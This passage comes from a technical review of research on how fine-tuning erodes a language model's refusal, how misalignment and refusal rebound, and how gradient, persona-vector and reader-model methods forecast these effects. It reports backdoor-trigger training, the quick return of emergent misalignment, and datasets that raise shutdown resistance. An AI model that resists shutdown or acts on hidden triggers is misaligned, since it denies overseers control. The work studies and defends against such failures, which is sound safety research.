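They tracked how often the model used deleted rules in its own sequences. This fell from about half to almost zero, starting with the rules closest to the visible symbols. They also tested whether the model still understood deleted rules when it read them, by swapping part of a sequence for a deleted synonym and comparing the activations. The activations stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude longer, and the model could still predict what came next. It started to treat the deleted synonyms as different symbols only much later.

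The explanation for the gap starts from the fact that Adam's steps have a size of about η, however large the gradient is. If every step pushes a weight the same way, it moves ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical distance is η√t. Covering a distance d therefore takes

- d/η steps under a steady push
- (d/η)² steps under random pushes

Suppression should follow the first formula, because the gradient consistently makes the deleted rules less likely. Representations should follow the second if no consistent gradient protects or attacks them and they merely drift as noise accumulates. Suppose suppression takes 1,000 steps and loss of the representations takes a million. Cutting the learning rate tenfold would have this effect:

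| Learning rate | Steps to suppress the behaviour | Steps to lose the representations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

A developer who makes up for the lower learning rate with ten times as many steps would suppress the behaviour just as much. But the random drift would be 1/√10, or about 32%, as large, so more of the representations would remain intact. Both formulas fitted well across the learning rates Luo and colleagues tested, from 0.00003 to 0.0003.

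Two further tests support the role of noise. The first changed the loss to ignore any symbol to which the model already gave a very low probability, which removed the steady push against deleted rules. Suppression then stopped at a low level, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. In the second, pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented this decay, while ordinary weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, could speed it up. Neither changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared. A penalty on distance from the starting weights may therefore do little to preserve refusal but still make it easier to restore.

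The experiment also tests first-order forecasting. Deleted rules at level ℓ disappeared in a time proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept. With three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. A simple model with fixed features gives the same formula, because the first gradient is weaker for higher levels. But when Luo and colleagues trained a linearized copy of the transformer, it matched the timing only at the bottom level and was too slow at the others. They don't know why the formula still fits the full transformer.

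### What happens in real languages

In a more natural test, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched randomly between English and French, then continued with English only. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after about step 100. When they reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered almost immediately. When they reintroduced it at about step 1,000 or later, the model took nearly as long to relearn French as a model trained only on English took to learn it. Results were similar with Turkish in place of French.

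The safe period was much shorter here than in the grammar, so other models may not show the grammar's gap of several orders of magnitude. Luo and colleagues checked the learning-rate formulas only in the grammar. In two Qwen coding models that they trained to use one formatting style, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

None of these models had learned to refuse, but the results fit those of Guo and colleagues, in which twenty-five steps removed refusal and ten examples restored it, while the longer run also damaged general knowledge. English-only training lowers the probability of French at every sentence, but Alpaca contains no harmful requests, so it affects refusal only through shared weights. Predicting how long refusal takes to disappear therefore requires knowing how much the weights that Alpaca changes overlap with those that refusal depends on, as well as the learning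 rate.

While suppression lasts, a suitable prompt may also fail to bring the behaviour back, even if the model still represents it. When Luo and colleagues started a sequence with text that used deleted rules, the model processed the text correctly but continued almost entirely with the rules it had kept.

### Elasticity and rebound

An older theory holds that models tend to return to their pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity between datasets, and large ones matter more. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that adding a little new data worsens the compression of each existing dataset in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining data is 10,000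 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer one further. They also report a "rebound": models with more alignment training reverted faster when trained in the opposite direction. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), larger models rebounded more strongly, declining faster at first and more slowly later.

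The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, but fine-tuning happens after pretraining and doesn't reuse the pretraining data. The theorem also depends on the amount of new data but not its content, so it can't explain why one harmless dataset damages refusal more than another.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound from the training step itself. Let S be the probability that a reply is aligned. Let a be the model's distribution over aligned replies, b its distribution over the others, and p the distribution of replies in the training data. In the simplest case, with replies of one token and a tangent kernel that treats every token separately, one step changes S by

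ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) × [(a − b)·p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²]

The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which depends on the training data. The other two terms are the rebound, which arises because a training step lowers the logits of the replies the model currently gives, with the largest drops for the most likely replies.

Suppose S is 0.9 and the training data resembles neither kind of reply, so the driving force is zero. Suppose also that the unaligned replies are spread evenly over ten options, so Σbᵢ² is 0.1. If the model always refuses with the same words, Σaᵢ² is 1 and the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals, Σaᵢ² is 0.1 and the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about one-eleventh as strong. A model that refuses in varied ways should therefore keep refusing for longer.

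Under the formula, S moves towards the value at which S Σaᵢ² equals (1 − S) Σbᵢ², which is 0.09 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Nothing in the formula specifically pulls the model back towards pretraining. S can approach this value from above or below, so a badly misaligned model should also be unstable.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on base models that had received only light instruction training. They taught the models to refuse with one fixed refusal, ten templates, varied refusals written by another model, or those varied refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on more varied refusals became safer. They also lost refusal more slowly when compared at the same safety rate, even when the later training used only harmless Alpaca data. Models trained on bad advice recovered after a few steps on good advice. The experiments don't measure the two forces directly,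 and they use very low learning rates, where the assumption of a stable kernel is most plausible.

### Earlier training leaves a trace

Two models can have the same S but different a and b, which changes the driving force when training on the original data resumes. Huang and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would relearn a behaviour faster if it had first been trained on it for longer. They trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until the measured behaviour was back at its starting level, then trained them on the original data again. Models with a longer first stage relearned safety, film-review sentiment and emergent misalignment faster.

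The trace was also visible before relearning began, in the log-probability that Gemma-2-2B gave to the safe replies from the first stage. In one run, the average per token was −1.38 (a probability of 25%) for the starting model, −1.15 (32%) after 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal, and −1.04 (35%) after 1,024 steps and a reversal. All three models behaved equally unsafely. A simple return to the pretrained state wouldn't leave this difference in probability. The same measurement on misaligned advice was noisier but also stayed above the starting value.

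### Restoring refusal with curvature

If fine-tuning leaves most of the structure behind refusal in place, a small, well-aimed update might restore it. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, looked for such an update with the mathematics of influence functions. They wanted to raise the loss on harmful text as much as possible while the loss on the task rose by at most 0.1. For small changes, the best direction is

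Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

where H is the curvature of the task loss. As in an influence function, the inverse keeps the update small in steep directions. They estimated H only for the LoRA weights and also limited the size of the step.

| Model | Harmful replies before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on Dolly | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
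| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The loss on the Dolly test rose only from 1.1–1.2 to 1.2–1.4, and Llama-3.1's maths accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.5%. But the restored refusal was shallow. When Bach and colleagues forced Llama-3.1 to begin its reply with four tokens that didn't refuse, attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before restoration and 47.4% for the original model. The method makes harmful text less likely, but that doesn't necessarily rebuild the model's original refusal mechanism.

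The evidence that the structure survives is also weaker than it looks. Losses before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.85 to 0.995 across harmful examples, and at −0.47 to 0.86 across other kinds of data. But a correlation ignores any shift that all examples share. If three harmful texts had losses of 6, 8 and 10 before fine-tuning and 3, 5 and 7 afterwards, the correlation would be 1, even though each text had become about 20 times more likely per token.

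### Which behaviours should return easily?

The five explanations agree that refusal is easy to lose, but they differ on what comes back:

| Explanation | Returns easily | Returns slowly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Broken connection near the output | Behaviours whose signal still appears in earlier layers | Behaviours whose signal has disappeared |
| Two timescales | Behaviours suppressed by short training or a low learning rate | Behaviours absent during long training at a high rate |
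| Rebound and earlier traces | Behaviours that earlier fine-tuning taught for longest | Behaviours the model has never practised |
| Elasticity | Behaviours common in the pretraining data | Behaviours taught by small datasets, including refusal |
| Restoration with curvature | Behaviours that can change where the task loss is flat | Behaviours that share steep directions with the task |

Elasticity fits the evidence so far least well. It doesn't explain Huang and colleagues' finding that a model relearns refusal faster the second time. It also suggests that more safety training should make refusal disappear faster. Guo and colleagues compared versions trained on 256 and 10,000 safety examples, using two models and two harmless datasets. The version with more safety training complied less in all four cases, by 5 to 26 points. This test isn't decisive, because Ji and colleagues found their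 rebound when training in the opposite direction, not on harmless data.

Most of these predictions require examining a model that has already been fine-tuned. The two-timescale prediction depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps, which a developer knows in advance. It still requires one earlier run to measure how long the representations last in a given model.

The same mechanisms can bring back bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good advice until they appeared normal, but a few training steps on bad advice made them misaligned again. The longer the original bad training lasted, the faster the misalignment returned, even though the models started the final stage with nearly the same measured misalignment.

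## Do gradients predict better than cheaper methods?

Gradient methods need access to a model's weights and usually a lot of computation. Methods that need less computation use only the model's activations, have a language model read the training data, or fine-tune briefly and test the result. A fair comparison would test all these methods on the same model, data and behaviour, but few studies have come close.

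### Projecting replies onto a trait direction

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A researcher finds one in much the same way as the refusal direction, by comparing activations with and without the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues then used these directions to score training data, with a quantity called the projection difference:

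projection difference = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the trait direction, x is a training prompt, y is the dataset's reply, y′ is the model's own reply to the same prompt, and a is the activation at one layer. A large positive result means the dataset's reply shows more of the trait than the model's own reply, so training on the dataset's reply should strengthen the trait.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the training reply has the activation (3, 4), which gives a projection of 5.

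| Activation on the model's own reply | Its projection | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| (3, 3.5) | 4.6 | 0.4 |

In the second case, the model already replies in nearly the same way, so training has little to teach it.

Runjin Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can identify data that will give a model a trait. The calculation uses only the starting model, so it can be done before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors taken from early in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining could still steer the finished chat model.

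A lasting direction helps only if fine-tuning moves the model along it, and that can depend on the training method. Nadaf cites an experiment in which LoRA training on insecure code moved a 32B model along the misaligned persona direction, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The alignment with that direction weakened as the LoRA rank rose and changed sign under full fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) likewise predicts that models will adopt a broad persona mainly when the training method has limited capacity and the data is covert or far from broad misalignment. The projection difference doesn't depend on the training method, so it would give the same forecast for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

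### Putting the trait into the influence formula

An influence function needs a behaviour score, and researchers often use the log-probability of a particular answer. Training examples can then score highly just for sharing words with that answer. Kowal and colleagues avoid this in *Concept Influence* by using the projection onto a trait direction, v·a(x), as the behaviour score. The rest of the formula stays the same:

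influence of z on the trait = −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here x is a test text, z is a training example and H is the curvature of the training loss. Kowal and colleagues also show that the projection difference is a rough approximation of this formula:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. The result is the first-order forecast for a gradient step on z.
2. By the chain rule, that forecast equals −vᵀM∇ₐL(z). The last factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation on z. M is a tangent kernel for activations, which determines how training on z moves the activation on x. Replace M with the identity matrix too.
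3. Replace −∇ₐL(z) with the activation on the training reply minus the activation on the model's own reply. This gives the projection difference.

Leaving out the model's own reply gives an even simpler score, the vector filter, v·a(x, y).

The second step, replacing M with the identity matrix, hurts predictions of off-target change the most. M is the only part of the formula that links the training example to a different prompt. Replacing it with the identity assumes that training changes the activation in the same way on every prompt.

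### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues compared four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their four datasets contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and maths mistakes, and each was half harmless and half flawed. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned again with LoRA. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 100 for evil and sycophancy.

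Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training Qwen on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1, while training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times higher.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Speed-up |
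|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | about 1 |

Only the vector filter is over 20 times faster. The times for the two gradient methods leave out the curvature calculation, so the real gap is wider.

The fast methods did well when the training topic was close to the trait. For evil in Qwen, they beat influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets. For sycophancy, the projection difference was the best of the four methods on those two datasets. But when the flawed data consisted of maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the examples that made Qwen evil, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. This is consistent with the loss of M, since a wrong sum has little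 obvious connection to evil and matters only through its effect on how the model responds to other prompts.

The comparison also favours the gradient methods because they used the fine-tuned model and the answers in which it showed the trait most strongly, while the fast methods used only the starting model. Some of the gradient methods' advantage on maths mistakes may therefore come from information that is available only after fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of starting and fine-tuned models to future work, so their results don't show that gradients would predict better before fine-tuning.

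On ordinary data, the simplest method did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. They ranked the examples and kept only the safest:

| Training data | Evil score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of it | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The evil scores are all low on a 100-point scale, so there was little harm to prevent.

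Kowal and colleagues also grouped examples by the features a sparse autoencoder found in them. For a question about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions identified groups about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence identified groups about conspiracy theories and criminality. Removing whole groups changed the evil score more when Concept Influence was used to choose them.

Another experiment tested the case where nobody has named the behaviour in advance. The researchers trained a 33-million-weight model to misbehave when its input contained a trigger, then looked for features that only this training had produced. Ranking the data by its influence on those features found the trigger examples with an average precision of up to 0.946, compared with 0.5 by chance. This method still requires training on the suspect data first.

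### Predicting which questions will go wrong

A misaligned model gives far more harmful answers to some questions than to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these differences from the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning. They measured how strongly each activation pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a linear formula to predict the harmlessness scores of answers after fine-tuning from those measurements. They used two 32B Qwen models fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code.

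On questions not used to fit it, the formula explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores. In the best case, its typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 from predicting the average score for every question. In the worst case, it was 20.8, compared with 24.0. Shuffling the scores 200 times never produced a fit as good as the real one.

Gradients do carry a predictive signal, but the method doesn't forecast a dataset's effect before training. Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to scores from the same fine-tuned model whose other answers it predicted, so using it requires training the model and judging many of its answers first. A stricter test would fit the formula on one dataset and predict the effects of another. The starting model's own score on each question would also be a useful baseline. Nadaf's first-step forecast ranked prompts without using any outcomes and explained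 about 60% of the variation between them, but it predicted log-probabilities rather than judged answers, so this figure isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' result.

A second result is closer to a forecast. Before training, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the directions along which the training prompts varied most. Prompts with more overlap later shifted more like the training prompts did. At the middle layer, a fitted curve explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when they measured overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. The overlap is a proxy for the tangent kernel that takes little compute. It predicts whether two prompts will shift together, but not whether their answers will become harmful.

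### Having a language model read the data

The yes-or-no forecasts in *Alignment Forecasting* don't require access to the target model's weights. Chen and colleagues tested them on 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure mode, with models and datasets held out from the forecaster's training. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a case where the failure increased gets a higher forecast than a case where it didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

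Frontier models that read 100 training examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A more structured method, which scored 0.801, had GPT-5 search the dataset for bad patterns and rate how coherently they pushed towards each failure. A logistic regression, fitted to the outcomes of earlier fine-tuning runs, then combined these ratings with how often each failure usually appears and how often the target model already showed it. The regression relied almost entirely on the dataset's highest rating for any failure, so the main signal was how bad the data was in general.

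The results are more modest when the forecasts are scored for calibration. The structured method had a Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, of 0.134 (lower is better). The failure increased in about 22% of cases, and always predicting 22% would score 0.172. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same ratings and rates without the regression, had a good AUC of 0.785 but a Brier score of 0.206, worse than the constant forecast. The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter ordinary chat data, misalignment fell on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

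*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, using datasets whose effects are difficult to guess. Machine learning researchers read examples from a dataset and picked which of eight behaviours it would induce. Most datasets induced several, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. But 67% of the datasets made a model resist shutdown more often, so always picking that behaviour would have beaten the researchers. When only the main intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% by chance.

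### Asking a model to predict itself

Chen and colleagues asked each target model to forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning. A model might have information about its own weights that an outside reader can't see in the data, but the forecasts had an AUC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so this may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

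Training a model to make these predictions helps to some extent. Chen and colleagues trained an open model, Inkling, on past outcomes, which raised its AUC from 0.553 to 0.682. Inkling was predicting outcomes for other models, but researchers have also trained models to imitate their own fine-tuned copies. The prompt contains a few training examples and an unrelated question, and the model learns to match the answer of a copy fine-tuned on that kind of data. This method beat simple baselines for mildly bad advice in a model with 4 billion weights, but not in one with 0.5 billion. It requires dozens of fine-tuned copies to learn from, and so far it has worked only for effects a person could also have anticipated.

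### Divergence and forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure that predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. The best they found was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. This is convenient because it doesn't require listing the abilities the model might lose.

They compared it with other measures in a small network that first learned to classify both digits and clothing, then trained further on digits alone. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a fitted curve explained:

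| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 96% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Change in activations | 52% to 55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

In this direct comparison, curvature did much worse than a simple output measure, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the old task, which should have helped curvature. Their updates may have been too large for a quadratic approximation, and SAFE-DRIFT seems to have the same problem.

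When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on maths, science or tool use, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning because they reached the same skill with less divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52, which explains about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

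Like the overlap score for finished updates, the divergence requires a trained model, but a developer can measure it during training and stop early. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in language models on tests of general ability, so their results don't show that divergence predicts the loss of refusal.

### Predicting the score, not the side effects

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a fine-tuning run will produce a good test score, not what else the run will change. It uses 14 statistics about the dataset, such as its size and share of duplicates, and 10 more from the first 100 training steps. A model fitted to earlier runs makes the prediction from these statistics.

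On 370 held-out runs of Qwen2.5-7B, the method's typical error was 1.47 points on a general knowledge test, compared with 7.43 for extrapolating from the loss after 100 steps and 2.11 for using results from smaller models. But the method had to be trained on hundreds of completed runs, and with only 400 runs of Llama-3-8B its error was 5.02 points. Luo and colleagues warn against using it as a safety filter. Still, the same features predicted scores on a truthfulness test to within about 2.2 points, so it would be worth testing whether they also predict refusal.

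### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Earliest use | What it predicts | Cost | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-step gradient forecast | Starting weights, data, test answers | Before training | Which prompts will shift most | A few hundred gradients | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 across prompts |
| Influence functions | Fine-tuned model, data, test answers | After training | Which examples matter most | About 19 minutes per 1,000 examples, plus curvature | Top tenth of data caused about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth |
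| Concept Influence | The same, plus a trait direction | After training | Which examples strengthen a trait | About the same | Beat influence functions on four datasets |
| Projection difference | Starting model, data, trait direction | Before training | Which examples strengthen a trait | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples | Best of four methods for sycophancy on two datasets |
| Vector filter | The same | Before training | Which examples show a trait | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples | Kept 5% of a dataset with no loss of skill and less harm |
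| Earlier activations | Starting model, judged answers from the fine-tuned model | After some testing | Scores on other questions | One pass per question | Explained up to 52% of variation |
| Language model reading the data | Data, outcomes of past runs | Before training | Whether a failure will increase | Reading 100 to 200 examples | AUC of 0.801 |
| Self-prediction | Data, the target model | Before training | Whether a failure will increase | One prompt | AUC of 0.448 without special training |
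| Divergence on the new task | Original and fine-tuned models | During training | How much ability is lost | Running both models on new-task prompts | Explained 71% of variation |
| TuneAhead | Data, 100 training steps, hundreds of past runs | After 100 steps | Test score | About 8 minutes | Error of 1.47 points |

The "best test" figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only a few studies compared methods head to head. Kowal and colleagues compared gradients with trait directions, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared curvature with divergence. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores did better than the WildGuard classifier. In Li and colleagues' search for harmful training examples, comparing activations beat every gradient method when harmful examples were rare. Chen and colleagues and Ye and colleagues tested no gradient methods, so nobody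 knows whether a gradient forecast would beat a language model that reads the data.

### The missing baseline

None of these studies compares its forecasts with fine-tuning the model briefly and testing its behaviour. Earlier results suggest that a brief run would be hard to beat. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets, harmful compliance after ten steps was within 1.3 points of its final level on one dataset and 3.4 points on the other, so a developer who stopped there would have had a good estimate. No gradient method has predicted a compliance rate.

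Forecasting with gradients may not take less compute than a short fine-tuning run. In Nadaf's runs, nearly all of the rise in the misalignment margin had happened by step 20, after about 320 training examples. Nadaf's forecast needed gradients for 454 texts, counting both training examples and test answers. A developer screening many datasets could reuse the test gradients, so each forecast would take less compute.

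A trial on a smaller model would take even less compute. Ye and colleagues started with datasets that had side effects in a model with 1.7 billion weights. Of these, 82% had the same effect in a model with 14 billion weights, and 72% had it in all five other models they tried. Among the datasets whose effects language models had failed to guess, only 53% had the same effect in all five. Because every dataset had already affected the small model, we can't tell from this experiment how often an effect would appear in a larger model but not in a small one. Chen and colleagues tested a related idea by giving frontier models the outcomes of weaker models trained on the same data. This did worse than their structured reading of the data.

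Short trials can fail too. A ten-step trial may show almost nothing if the learning rate rises slowly at the start, and it would miss damage that builds up late, such as the loss of representations in Luo, Lee and colleagues' grammar experiments. A trial also gives one result for the whole dataset, so finding the responsible examples would take a separate run for each candidate group. Gradients and projections can score every example in a single pass.
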